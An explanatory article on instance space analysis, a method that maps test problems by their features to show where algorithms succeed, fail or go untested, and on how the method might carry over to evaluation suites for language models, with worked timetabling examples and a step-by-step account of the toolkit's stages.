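# Instance space analysis applied to AI evaluation suites

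## What an average score hides and what instance space analysis proposes

Instance space analysis is a method for testing algorithms. It measures a set of features of each test problem and uses them to place the problem as a point on a two-dimensional map, called the instance space. It then marks where each algorithm does well, where it does badly and where nobody has tested it. Kate Smith-Miles, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, developed the method with colleagues, mostly in the 2010s, starting with graph colouring. Other researchers have since applied it to new kinds of test; *instancespace* (2025), which presents a Python version of the software, lists autonomous driving among the uses.

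People who evaluate AI models face a similar problem to people who test algorithms. They assemble test items, often from several benchmarks, into an evaluation suite. They then run a model on the suite and publish an aggregate score, usually the share of items the model answered correctly. Whether this kind of map would help them depends on what the aggregate score leaves out.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

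Take a suite of 100 items, 80 short and 20 long, and two models with these results:

| | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 72 (90%) | 64 (80%) |
| Long | 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| Whole suite | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

The models tie on the aggregate score. But if users send short and long items in equal numbers, model A should score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%, and model B should still score 80%. More generally, if a share *s* of real use is long, A's expected score is 90 − 50*s* per cent and B's stays at 80, so they tie only when *s* is 0.2, the share chosen by whoever built the suite.

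Model A's trouble with long items is a hidden failure, which means poor performance on a group of tested items that the aggregate score conceals. Anyone with the item-by-item results can find it by sorting them by length, without running new tests. The estimate will be rough, because A's 40% is based on twenty items and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

Suppose next that some users send long documents in Portuguese, but every item in the suite is in English. This is a coverage gap, a region of possible and relevant items that the suite does not test. Breaking down the hundred existing results in different ways will not reveal it, because none of them concerns Portuguese. Model B may handle such documents very well or very badly. To notice the gap, an evaluator needs a description of the items that could be in the suite, made independently of its current contents.

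Even the easier of these two jobs needs item-level records, which evaluators often fail to keep. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run produces item-level evidence and that evaluators routinely discard it once they have computed the total. To show that keeping it is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, although the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Item-level results cannot be reconstructed from the total alone. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a constructed case of 100 items scored before and after an alteration. Either no item's score changes, or 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 deteriorate by 0.20. The mean change is zero in both cases, so no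 statistical technique can tell from the mean which one happened.

Ties like the one in the table do occur. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, describe two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One does better on adjective order and the other on logical deduction.

### Rice's algorithm selection problem

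The idea that performance depends on measurable properties of the problem is much older than instance space analysis. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice posed the algorithm selection problem, the problem of predicting which of several suitable algorithms will do best on a given problem. He developed his approach for programs that solve partial differential equations, and later researchers applied it to sorting, forecasting and classification (Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues, 2017, *Instance spaces for machine learning classification*).

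The scheme has four parts: a space of problems; a space of features, where *f*(*x*) is the list of measurements for problem *x*; a space of algorithms; and a space of performance values, where *y*(α, *x*) is how well algorithm α did on problem *x*. The tester runs every algorithm on a sample of problems and fits a model that predicts *y* from the features. When a new problem arrives, the tester measures its features and picks the algorithm with the best predicted performance. In the example above, the feature is length, and the tester sends short items to A and long ones to B. With half the items long, that rule should score 85%, better than either model alone.

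Selection of this kind pays only if no single algorithm wins everywhere, and here the literature usually invokes the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that search for a good value of an unknown function *f* by evaluating it at one point after another. Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of values that an algorithm has found after *m* distinct evaluations. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

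$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible function. A toy case shows why. If there are two points to try and each can have the value 0 or 1, there are four possible functions. An algorithm that tries the first point first finds a 1 immediately in two of the four, and so does an algorithm that starts with the second point. Superiority on some functions has to come out of performance on the others. Wolpert and Macready drew a practical moral, that comparisons on "a few sample problems are of limited utility" as a guide to other problems.

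The theorem is easy to overuse, though, because it gives every possible function equal weight, and real problems are not equally likely. If functions with a 1 at the first point are more common in practice, the first algorithm is better. Wolpert and Macready state explicitly that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets. The theorem is therefore a reason to ask on which problems an algorithm's advantage holds, but answering that takes experiments. It is even less informative about language models, which are not searching an arbitrary function. One model may well beat another on every kind of item that anybody cares about.

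### From a selection rule to a map

Smith-Miles arrived at the map through Rice's work. Her survey *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009) started from the observation that machine-learning researchers had treated Rice's question as a learning task since the early 1990s, while other disciplines worked on it separately and under other names. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a later survey, describes hers as the first extensive survey in the area. According to MATILDA, her group's online library of maps and tools, the method then developed through three papers on graph colouring published between 2012 and 2015.

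A selection rule recommends an algorithm, but it doesn't show what kind of problem defeats an algorithm or whether the sample of problems was any good. Instance space analysis takes the same table of features and results and adds a projection, which reduces each problem's many feature values to two coordinates so that a person can see the whole sample at once. On that plane, the analyst outlines each algorithm's footprint, the region where evidence indicates good performance, and estimates the boundary of the region where problems could lie. *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing* (Smith-Miles and Muñoz, 2022), the standard account of the method, also distinguishes the set of all relevant problems from the subset that has results. Coverage gaps are the relevant problems outside that subset.

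They set out six steps:

1. Collect the data: feature values for every instance (their word for a test problem), and a performance measure for every algorithm on every instance.
2. Decide what counts as good performance, select the features that best explain it, and construct the two-dimensional space with its boundary.
3. Train a machine-learning model to predict, from an instance's position, which algorithms will do well on it.
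4. Draw the footprints and measure them.
5. Study the map, both for what it shows about the algorithms and for whether the data were sufficient.
6. If they were not, add instances, algorithms or features and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The loop in step 6 is important because a first map often shows that the instances cluster in one corner, or that the features fail to predict performance in some region. The axes themselves may then change on the next round. Smith-Miles and Muñoz's toolkit does not generate new instances to specification, because that step depends so heavily on the type of problem. In step 2, an analyst may call an algorithm good if it passes a fixed threshold, such as 80% accuracy, or if it comes within some margin of the best competitor. Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary but significant for the final results.

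### The case against averages on inherited tests

Smith-Miles and Muñoz criticize researchers' habit of running a new algorithm on a well-known test set from the literature and declaring success if its average beats the competition. They see two faults in this. Researchers have no way to check whether the inherited instances are diverse and unbiased enough to support a general conclusion, which is roughly the coverage gap. The average also hides how performance varies with the type of instance, which is roughly the hidden failure.

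Algorithms can also become too closely suited to a shared test set. Muñoz and colleagues discuss this problem for the UCI repository, the collection of datasets on which most machine-learning researchers of the time tested their classifiers. Researchers' familiarity with those datasets influences the design of new algorithms, which may then suit the repository better than they suit, for instance, medical diagnosis. Muñoz and colleagues call a set of instances adequate if it is diverse enough to expose where an algorithm does badly as well as where it does well. An average score on the set cannot establish whether it is adequate.

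As a worked example, Smith-Miles and Muñoz's 2022 paper compares two strong entrants from a 2007 competition, SACP and TSCS, on 8,199 university timetabling instances. SACP produced the better timetable on 26% of them, TSCS on 29%, and they tied on 45%, so overall they appear almost equal. The map links the differences to a property called slack, the number of seats in all the rooms minus the number that the courses need. SACP tends to win when slack is above 400, and TSCS when it is between 200 and 400. The map also exposed a problem with the instances. Only 21 of the 8,199 were real timetables, all from the University of Udine, and they had far fewer conflicts between teachers than the randomly generated ones, so testing on random instances alone would have given little indication of performance on Udine's timetables.

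In practical terms, the average hid less than the map suggests. A selector that chose by position on the map picked a winning algorithm 87.7% of the time, against 74.4% for always using TSCS. But the selector's timetables averaged 948.9 clashes, compared with 949.9 for TSCS alone and 948.1 for a perfect selector. Researchers can learn a good deal from the regional pattern about how the two algorithms behave, but a university that always used TSCS would have had almost no more clashes on these instances. A map therefore needs the size of the differences reported alongside it.

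### From algorithms and instances to models and test items

MATILDA's mapped problems range from graph colouring to facial age estimation but include no language-model suite, and no published study appears to have taken such a suite through all six steps. Replacing "algorithm" with "AI model" and "instance" with "test item" affects every part of Rice's scheme, not only its vocabulary.

The features change most when instance space analysis is applied to AI benchmarks. A program can count rooms and compute slack from the formal description of a timetabling instance. A question in a reasoning benchmark is text, and although a program can count its words, its difficulty more likely depends on the knowledge or the number of inferences it requires, which somebody has to judge. Muñoz and colleagues' study of machine learning classifiers does not solve this problem, because each of its 235 instances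 is an entire dataset with statistical properties that a program can compute. Luo and colleagues map items without features, placing them by which models answered them correctly. Their map can expose differences between models, but a question that no model has attempted has no position on it, so evaluators still need features to see what the suite is missing.

Performance is also measured more coarsely. Two timetabling programs can differ by a single clash, whereas a model is normally either right or wrong on an item. If "good" means beating the other models, there will be ties on most items. The two models in the opening example, for instance, must agree on at least 60 of the 100. An evaluator would probably do better to run each item several times and set a threshold on the success rate. The score also depends on how the evaluator extracts an answer. Luo and colleagues point out that scoring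 the letter of a multiple-choice option and scoring its full text can give different patterns of right and wrong answers for the same model.

The subject of the test is also less clear for a language model than for SACP, which is a fixed program. A language model's results depend on its version, the prompt, any tools it can call and the scorer. Reynolds wants evaluators to record all of these with each item's result so that later users can check claims against them. A footprint therefore describes a model under stated conditions.

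Models are also not independent of one another in the way that competing algorithms can be. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and warns that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Their footprints would therefore provide much less evidence than those of 4,000 independent models. The paper also tested how much of the pattern of right and wrong answers a single general ability could explain. One general factor separated correct from incorrect held-out responses with an AUC of 0.90 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), and adding a factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. If that holds for other suites, a stronger model's footprint will often contain a weaker one's, and the map will mainly show a slope from easy to hard. The map could still help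 find gaps, but it would show fewer reversals like the one between A and B.

Finally, Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the set of all relevant problems ill-defined even for timetabling. There an analyst can at least limit the features, since a graph's density must lie between 0 and 1. Nobody has a comparable limit on what people may ask a language model. An evaluator has to decide which items are relevant before counting an empty region of the map as a coverage gap, and has to find out separately how often each kind of item occurs in use. The 65% for model A in the opening example required such a figure, the half-and-half split, which neither the suite nor a map of it could have supplied.

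## How the map is built from features and results

The toolkit that Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe turns a single table into two coordinates for every item by running three programs in sequence. PRELIM prepares the data, SIFTED selects the features and PILOT computes the projection. A fourth program, CLOISTER, then estimates the boundary. Each program has settings that change the resulting map, and some defaults that work for timetables would cause problems with questions written for a language model.

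### The input table

Each row of the table is one instance. The columns hold its name, its feature values, one performance figure for each algorithm and, optionally, its source. The timetabling study had 32 feature columns and two performance columns. Some features were counts, such as the number of rooms. Others described the graph that links courses that cannot run at the same time, and two came from the result of running a quick colouring procedure on that graph.

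For a language-model suite, each row would be a question. The feature columns might hold its word count or the number of inferences it requires, and each performance column would hold one model's success rate under fixed conditions. Every entry must be a number, so an evaluator first has to convert categories, such as the question's language, into numerical columns. The toolkit can handle a few empty cells, but Smith-Miles and Muñoz advise against leaving more than a small minority empty. In archives such as OpenEval, the number of models varies widely between datasets, so an evaluator would have to keep only the items and models that overlap.

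### Labelling good performance and rescaling

PRELIM (Preparation for Learning of Instance Meta-data) first labels each performance result as good or not good. The criterion can be absolute, meaning a fixed threshold, or relative, meaning a margin from the best result on that instance.

Suppose three models attempt two items many times. On the easier item they succeed 90%, 88% and 50% of the time, and on the harder one 30%, 29% and 10%. With an absolute threshold of 80%, the first two models count as good on the easier item and no model counts as good on the harder one. With a relative rule that accepts anything within 5% of the best score, the first two count as good on both. Now add a fourth model that succeeds on 60% of its attempts at the harder item. Under the relative rule, the first two no longer count as good on that item, although their own results have not changed.

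Besides setting the labels, the relative rule in Smith-Miles and Muñoz's pseudocode replaces each performance figure with its shortfall from the best, and the later programs use those shortfalls. Adding one strong model can therefore change the performance column of every other model. This may suit someone choosing between models, since only the differences matter to that decision. The absolute rule makes more sense for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is good enough to use at all.

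PRELIM then rescales the columns in three steps. It limits outliers by pulling any feature value more than five interquartile ranges from the median back to that limit (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values). It applies a Box–Cox transformation, which makes a lopsided distribution more symmetrical:

$$f' = \begin{cases} (f^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda & \lambda \neq 0 \\ \ln f & \lambda = 0 \end{cases}$$

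Here *f* is the feature value, shifted to be positive, and the program estimates λ from the data. Finally, PRELIM standardises each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Instance Space Analysis*, the Python version's documentation on the public package index PyPI, recommends making the data close to normally distributed because PILOT fits straight-line relationships.

These steps suit continuous measurements such as slack, but the first one can erase a rare yes-or-no feature. Suppose 10% of the items in a suite contain a diagram, coded 1, and the rest are coded 0. The median and both quartiles are 0, so the interquartile range is 0 and the only permitted value is 0. PRELIM would reset every 1 to 0, removing the feature before anyone could check whether diagrams cause failures. The same would happen to any yes-or-no feature present in fewer than a quarter of the items. The analyst can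 turn the limit off, and would need to for many features of benchmark questions.

### Choosing the features

SIFTED (Selection of Instance Features to Explain Difficulty) reduces the feature list in two rounds. In the first, it calculates the Pearson correlation between every feature and every algorithm's performance, and sets to zero any correlation that is not significant at the 5% level. It then keeps the most strongly correlated feature for each algorithm, plus any feature whose absolute correlation with at least one algorithm is 0.3 or more.

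A correlation of 0.3 is hard to reach when answers are scored right or wrong. Suppose half the items in a suite require arithmetic, and a model fails 30% of those and 10% of the others. Its failure rate is three times as high on the arithmetic items, but the correlation between requiring arithmetic and failing is only 0.25, which is the covariance (0.05) divided by the product of the standard deviations (0.5 and 0.4). SIFTED would discard the feature unless it was the best one for some model. Errors in measuring a feature usually weaken its correlations further, so SIFTED can drop a property that matters because annotators rated it inconsistently.

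Pearson correlation also measures only straight-line association. If a model fails on very short and very long items but succeeds on those in between, its scores may show no correlation with length. The timetabling program TSCS partly fits this pattern because it tends to win at medium levels of slack, although the feature selection in that study did keep slack.

The second round removes redundant features. SIFTED groups the surviving features by *k*-means clustering, with 1 − |ρ| as the dissimilarity between two features whose correlation is ρ. Two features therefore count as similar if they rise together or if one falls as the other rises, as the shares of common and rare words in a question do. The analyst sets the number of clusters, which must be at least three and defaults to ten.

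SIFTED then takes one feature from each cluster and tests how well that combination predicts the labels from PRELIM. It compresses the combination into a temporary two-dimensional map and trains a random forest for each algorithm. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the instances, so each tree's error can be measured on the instances left out of its sample. SIFTED keeps the combination with the lowest average error. If there are 1,000 or more combinations, the Python version searches them with a genetic algorithm instead of trying them all. Ten clusters of two features each are enough to pass that threshold, since they give 1,024 combinations.

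In the timetabling study, this procedure cut 32 features to seven, which cover the size of the problem, the tightness of its constraints and the structure of its conflicts. It kept these seven because they help predict how SACP and TSCS perform, not to describe timetables as fully as possible.

This aim can hide coverage gaps. In the all-English suite that lacked Portuguese documents, a language column would contain the same value in every row. A constant doesn't correlate with anything, so SIFTED would drop the column and the map would have no direction representing language. The method can show that a suite has few items of some kind, but to show that it has none, the analyst needs a feature on which the existing items already differ and the missing ones would be extreme. Otherwise, someone has to notice the omission and add some Portuguese items with results.

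### From features to two coordinates

PILOT (Projecting Instances with Linearly Observable Trends) turns the selected features into a position on the map. It looks for three matrices, *A*, *B* and *C*, that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\|F - BZ\|^2 + \|Y - CZ\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = AF$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *F* is the table of selected features after rescaling, with one row for each of the *m* features and one column for each of the *n* items.
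- *Y* is the matching table of results, with one row for each algorithm or model.
- *A* is the projection. It has two rows and *m* columns, and multiplying it by an item's features gives the item's two coordinates.
- *Z* holds those coordinates for all *n* items.
- *B* and *C* convert coordinates back into estimates. *BZ* estimates every feature value from map position alone, and *CZ* does the same for every result.
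- ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the features from the map, and the second is the same error for the results. Each row of *B* or *C* contains two slopes, one for each axis, so each estimated feature or result rises or falls at a constant rate across the map. PILOT searches for the two axes on which these straight-line trends best fit all the features and results.

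The condition *Z* = *AF* means that once *A* is fixed, an item's position depends only on its features. Results influence the choice of *A*, but two items with identical features always share a point, even if every model passes one and fails the other. An evaluator can therefore place a new item on the map before any model has attempted it.

For the timetabling instances, PILOT produced this projection:

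| Feature | Effect on horizontal position | Effect on vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of colours (from the quick colouring procedure) | −0.98 | 0.30 |
| Average number of teacher conflicts per course | 0.90 | −0.26 |
| Average number of suitable rooms per course | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Number of courses | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Number of lectures | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| Number of rooms | −0.67 | 0.32 |
| Slack | 0.67 | 1.07 |

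The features are in standardised units, so an instance with one unit more slack lies 0.67 further right and 1.07 higher. If its rooms feature is also one unit higher, the horizontal effects cancel and it lies about 1.39 higher. Smith-Miles and Muñoz read the table the same way, with larger problems towards the left and tightly constrained ones towards the bottom. Each axis combines several features, so an instance can be at the top because it has plenty of slack, because each course fits many rooms, or because of several smaller effects combined.

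The formula also implicitly weights features and results by how many features and models there are, because after standardisation each feature and each model contributes the same amount of variation to be explained. With ten features and a hundred models, the results have ten times the weight of the features. If eighty of those models are fine-tuned versions of one base model, as could easily happen with entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, that base model's weaknesses will largely determine the axes. An evaluator would do better to keep one or two models from each family.

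Large groups of items also have more influence on the projection, because the errors are summed over items. A benchmark with 5,000 questions therefore affects it far more than one with 200. Smith-Miles and Muñoz mention later work on selecting a subset of instances during pre-processing, because over-represented types can distort both feature selection and the projection.

### Equally good maps

Muñoz and colleagues, who introduced PILOT in their study of machine-learning classifiers, proved that the optimization problem has infinitely many optimal solutions. Given any solution and any invertible 2 × 2 matrix *M*, replacing *A* with *MA*, *B* with *BM*⁻¹ and *C* with *CM*⁻¹ leaves every estimate and the error unchanged, because *M*⁻¹ cancels *M*. But the map may be rotated, reflected, or stretched to ten times its width. Thirty runs from random starting points on their data all reached the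 same error, to within numerical precision.

To choose among these solutions, the toolkit computes the distance between every pair of items, once using all the selected features and once on the map, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of distances. By default it runs the search thirty times and keeps the solution with the highest correlation. In the classifier study that correlation was 0.80, so most pairs of datasets that looked far apart on the map did differ substantially in their features, though there were plenty of exceptions.

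This rule penalises maps stretched so far in one direction that they misrepresent distances. It does not distinguish between maps that differ only by rotation or reflection, because these leave all distances unchanged. "Left" and "top" therefore have meaning only through the table of coefficients, and two analysts with the same data may publish maps that look different but contain the same information. The rule also compares only thirty of infinitely many candidates, so another run may find a map that preserves distances slightly better.

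### What a flat map must merge

Suppose a map of items with three features uses the projection

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An item with features (1, 0, 0) has coordinates (1, 0). An item with features (0, 1, 1) has first coordinate 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and second coordinate 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so its coordinates are also (1, 0). The two items differ on every feature, and the distance between them is √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, or about 1.73, in the original space but zero on the map.

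A different choice of *A* could separate this pair, but only by merging others. When three features are reduced to two coordinates, an item can always change in at least one direction without moving on the map. Here that direction is (−1, 1, 1), so every item on the line through (1, 0, 0) in that direction lands on the same point. The timetabling study uses seven features, so its map has at least five independent directions of this kind. Curved projections have the same problem, because no continuous rule can give every combination of three or more features its own point on a plane. How much this matters in practice depends on how many independent dimensions the results have, which has to be measured for language-model benchmarks.

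An empty region of the map means the suite has no items with the combinations of features that would fall there, but because of this loss, a full region may still be missing some of its combinations. For example, an evaluator could fill the point (1, 0) with items like (1, 0, 0) and have no test of (0, 1, 1), which falls at the same point. Before calling a region covered, it is worth checking the original feature table to see which items the region contains.

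### Linear trends or principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to compress many columns into two. It finds the directions in which the features vary most. Deleting the second term of the formula above gives PCA, which reconstructs only the features and does not use the results.

Smith-Miles's group used PCA for their earlier maps of graph colouring. Muñoz and colleagues found PCA somewhat unsatisfactory for predicting performance, because the direction in which problems vary most may not be the direction in which they get harder. They wanted people to be able to see difficulty increase from one side of the map to the other, and to see which features increase in the same direction. Straight-line trends make that comparison easy. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) also distinguishes PILOT from PCA by its use of performance data.

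On the 235 datasets of the classifier study, with ten features and ten classifiers, PILOT's total error was 1,866, compared with 2,040 for axes from PCA. The standardised tables contain about 4,700 units of variation, so PILOT accounted for about 60% of it, a modest improvement on PCA's 57% or so. Muñoz and colleagues also calculated a lower bound of 1,722, the error that would remain if each dataset could go anywhere on the plane regardless of its features. PILOT's error is 144 higher because it makes position depend on features alone.

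The trends also fit some features and classifiers much better than others. Map position explained 91% of the variation in one feature, the share of a dataset's points that lie on the border between classes, but only 12% in another. The figure was 81% for the *k*-nearest neighbours classifier and 37% for quadratic discriminant analysis. A reader who saw only the map might trust both classifiers' trends equally. Publishing these percentages beside it would prevent that, and the toolkit already has everything needed to compute them.

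Other projections are nonlinear. *Instance Space Analysis for the Car Sequencing Problem* (2020) mapped the same instances with PCA and with two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, which mainly try to keep neighbours together. On the PCA map, the instances from the existing literature lay mostly along the bottom, and the newly generated ones filled much of the rest. t-SNE has a practical drawback for testing because it arranges a given set of items without producing a rule for placing new ones.

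Sim and Hart, in *Evolutionary Approaches to Improving the Layouts of Instance-Spaces*, made the strongest case that linear projections lose useful information. They took 950 instances of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, and two programs that solve it. Using 60% of the instances, they evolved formulas that place instances won by the same program close together. They then tested how well a classifier could use map position to predict the winner on the other 40%. With all 17 features and a nearest-neighbour classifier, the evolved formulas reached about 97%, against 85% for PCA and 86% for UMAP. Always predicting the more frequent winner would have scored 80%, so PCA improved on that baseline by only about 5 percentage points.

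Sim and Hart did not compare their evolved maps with PILOT, so their results do not show that the evolved maps are better. They also acknowledge that their maps may be harder for people to interpret, and that several place many instances on exactly the same point. This overlap is fine for picking a program, but it is a serious defect in a map meant to show what a suite has left untested. PILOT's linear projection seems better for that purpose, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

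They also compared the distance between features with the difference in performance for pairs of instances won by the same program. They found very little correlation, so similar features did not reliably mean similar performance. If test questions behave like this, a model's success on one question will be of little use for predicting its results on nearby questions, whichever projection the evaluator uses.

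### How the map depends on the models tested

Results affect the map at several stages. They determine which features pass the correlation filter, and SIFTED uses labels derived from them to select a combination of features. They also make up the second term in PILOT's formula. The map of a set of items therefore depends on how the particular models tested performed on them.

Changing one model can change which questions share a position on the map, as a simplified case shows. Suppose questions have three features: length, the number of inferences needed and the rarity of the vocabulary. The features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Model A's success depends entirely on length and model B's entirely on inferences. A flat map can keep only two of the features. Under PCA, any two are equally good, because each choice loses the same amount of variation. PILOT keeps length and inferences, because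 dropping either would also lose one model's results. If model B is replaced by a model whose success depends on vocabulary, PILOT keeps length and vocabulary instead. Two questions that differ only in vocabulary therefore have the same position on the first PILOT map and different positions on the second.

Changing the definition of "good" can have a similar effect. Under an absolute rule, a stricter threshold changes the labels but not the performance figures, and a different combination of features may then predict the labels best. Under the relative rule, a new top model changes both the labels and the performance figures.

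New instances can change the map too, and Muñoz and colleagues warn that their ten features may change with a larger collection of datasets. Redrawing the map occasionally is a small burden for algorithms that stay in use for years. But language models are replaced much faster, and a map built on last year's models will emphasise whatever was hard for those models.

An evaluator can keep the axes fixed and add new models to the existing map, as MATILDA allows for its library problems, so that results from different dates remain comparable. But a new model may have a weakness tied to a feature that SIFTED discarded because it made no difference to the older models, and its failures will then be scattered over the map without a visible pattern. Rebuilding the map might reveal the pattern but would break the comparison with earlier results. It seems sensible to keep the old map and also build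 a new one, and to check how stable the map is by rebuilding it several times with one model family left out or with a slightly different threshold. If a gap appears in only some of the versions, it is weak evidence that new tests are needed.

Testing on fresh items is also important because SIFTED may compare hundreds of feature combinations on the same items, so the winning combination will do well partly by chance. The toolkit cross-validates its later predictions, but by then it has used every item to choose the features and axes. Sim and Hart set aside their test instances before they evolved the map, which is safer.

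Rasulo, Handl and colleagues point out in a short paper in *Late-Breaking Abstracts* (Mora, Esparcia-Alcázar and Cruz, 2025) that instance space analysis has no built-in way to handle an algorithm's parameters. An analyst can enter each configuration as a separate algorithm, but the number of columns soon becomes unmanageable. They propose grouping configurations by simple rules and treating each group as one algorithm, which they illustrate on synthetic data. Evaluators of language models would quickly face the same problem, since one model with five prompts, three tool settings and two reasoning budgets has thirty configurations.

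### The software

The original toolkit is written in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, and also runs the calculations for the MATILDA website. On the site, researchers can download data for the library problems, add an algorithm's results to an existing map or upload their own table. Muñoz reports in *MATILDA* that the platform has more than 200 registered users and has processed over 3,000 jobs since it opened in 2019. He has led a redesign since 2023, and a new version is planned for mid-2026.

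The 2025 Python package *instancespace* reproduces the functions of the MATLAB code and addresses MATILDA's difficulty with large jobs, which matters for suites with tens of thousands of questions. Users can run its stages separately, so it would suit rebuilding a map repeatedly to check its stability. Its developers describe it as research code without guarantees. They recommend giving PILOT no more than ten features, because meaningful linear trends become hard to identify with more. An earlier Python version on PyPI, *PyISpace*, contains only some of the MATLAB tools.

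## How the map marks strengths, weaknesses and empty regions

PILOT plots the instances as points on a plane, and three other programs in the toolkit add the markings. PYTHIA predicts from an instance's position which algorithms will do well on it, TRACE outlines the footprints, and CLOISTER estimates the boundary.

### Predicting performance from position

PYTHIA trains a support vector machine for each algorithm. This classifier uses only the two map coordinates and looks for the border, often a curved one, that best separates the instances on which the algorithm was good from those on which it was not. For a new instance, PYTHIA recommends, among the algorithms it predicts will be good, the one whose classifier has the highest precision, the share of its "good" predictions that were right. If it predicts that none will be good, it recommends the algorithm with the best average performance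 and flags the instance as lacking a strong algorithm.

In the timetabling study, a program was "good" on an instance if it matched or beat the other program. Predictions of good performance were correct 92.5% of the time for SACP and 91.3% for TSCS, and Smith-Miles and Muñoz conclude that such predictions can be trusted. Predictions that a program would not be good are much less reliable. The TSCS classifier found only 76.8% of the instances on which TSCS was good. By calculation from these figures, about 46% of its predictions that TSCS would not be good were wrong, so an area's position outside the predicted good region does not show that the program is weak there.

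Accuracy figures also need a baseline. The TSCS classifier was right on 77.3% of instances, but TSCS was good on 74.4% of them, so always answering "good" would have done nearly as well. *Enhanced instance space analysis for the maximum flow problem* (Alipour, Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2022) provides a more extreme case. It compares four programs that calculate how much of a commodity a network can carry from one point to another. One of them, Hi_PR, was good on only 8.1% of networks, so always answering "not good" would have been right 91.9% of the time, while its classifier was right 81.9% of the time. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the classifier was still useful. When it predicted "good", it was right 28.2% of the time, more than three times the base rate.

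PYTHIA's rule for choosing between algorithms also has a weakness, because it uses a single precision figure for each classifier across the whole map. Christiansen and Smith-Miles (2025), in *Instance Space Analysis for the Quadratic Assignment Problem*, compared two programs, BMA and MMAS, that assign facilities to locations to keep transport costs low. BMA did no worse than MMAS over large parts of the map, so its classifier had high precision and the rule recommended BMA even in a region where MMAS was better. When they instead used each classifier's confidence at the instance's position, the share of instances for which they picked the best program rose from 71% to 84%.

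### Outlining the footprints

TRACE (Triangulation with Removal of Areas with Contradicting Evidence) uses observed results, not PYTHIA's predictions. For each algorithm, it finds dense clusters among the instances labelled good, leaving out isolated points. It draws a tight polygon around each cluster, and the polygons together form the algorithm's footprint. It builds separate footprints for good performance and best performance.

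Three measures describe a footprint:

- Area is its size as a percentage of the region that the tested instances span.
- Density is the number of instances per unit of area, as a percentage of the average for the map. A footprint with a density of 50% has half as much evidence behind each unit of area as the map as a whole.
- Purity is the share of instances inside the footprint on which the algorithm is good.

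Smith-Miles and Muñoz's pseudocode calculates purity as the share of instances in a footprint that are good, and Alipour and colleagues state this definition explicitly. One sentence in Smith-Miles and Muñoz's paper instead describes purity as the share of all good instances that fall inside the footprint. If a footprint contains 50 instances, 40 of them good, and the whole map has 100 good instances, purity is 80% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

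The "removal" in TRACE's name applies only where two algorithms' best-performance footprints overlap. TRACE compares the algorithms' purities within the overlap and takes the area away from the one with the lower purity. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* follows the same rule. Any difference in purity is enough, so an algorithm that is best on 51% of the instances in the overlap keeps all of it. If the purities are equal, both algorithms keep the area.

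TRACE draws a good-performance footprint as a polygon around good instances, but bad ones may lie among them, and only the purity figure shows how many. Because a footprint can hide failures, it helps to list the failed items inside it and check whether they have something in common. Footprints from small suites need particular care, because three neighbouring successes can be enough to start one when there are 60 or fewer good items. The minimum cluster size is normally about a twentieth of the good instances, but it is never below three or above 50.

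### What the timetabling map revealed

The 8,199 timetabling instances came from three sources. A published generator produced the random ones. Smith-Miles and her colleagues then adjusted that generator to produce instances that were more like real timetables and better at showing differences in the two programs' performance. The University of Udine supplied the 21 real ones.

| Source | Instances | SACP better | TSCS better | Tied |
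|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,492 | 475 | 957 | 3,060 |
| Adjusted to be more realistic | 3,686 | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 |
| Udine | 21 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 8,199 | 2,096 | 2,409 | 3,694 |

TSCS wins more often overall, but only because of the random instances. Without them, SACP leads by 1,621 wins to 1,452, so the overall winner depends on how many random timetables the researchers generated. The table alone shows this, but the map also shows which properties go with which results. Many of the ties lie together at the lower right, among small problems with many conflicts between teachers. Some instances there are easy for both programs and others are equally hard for both, a difference that win counts don't show.

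The footprints were as follows:

| | Area | Density | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACP, good | 77.3% | 100.5% | 81.5% |
| TSCS, good | 80.2% | 103.7% | 82.1% |
| SACP, best | 36.5% | 89.1% | 74.7% |
| TSCS, best | 29.6% | 116.1% | 73.0% |

SACP has the larger area of best performance, but less evidence supports it, and Smith-Miles and Muñoz conclude that neither program has a substantial advantage. About a third of the map belongs to neither best footprint, because those regions have too few instances or the results there are too mixed. The good-performance footprints cover most of the map but are not very selective. SACP was good on 70.6% of all instances, and purity inside its footprint is only 11 percentage points higher.

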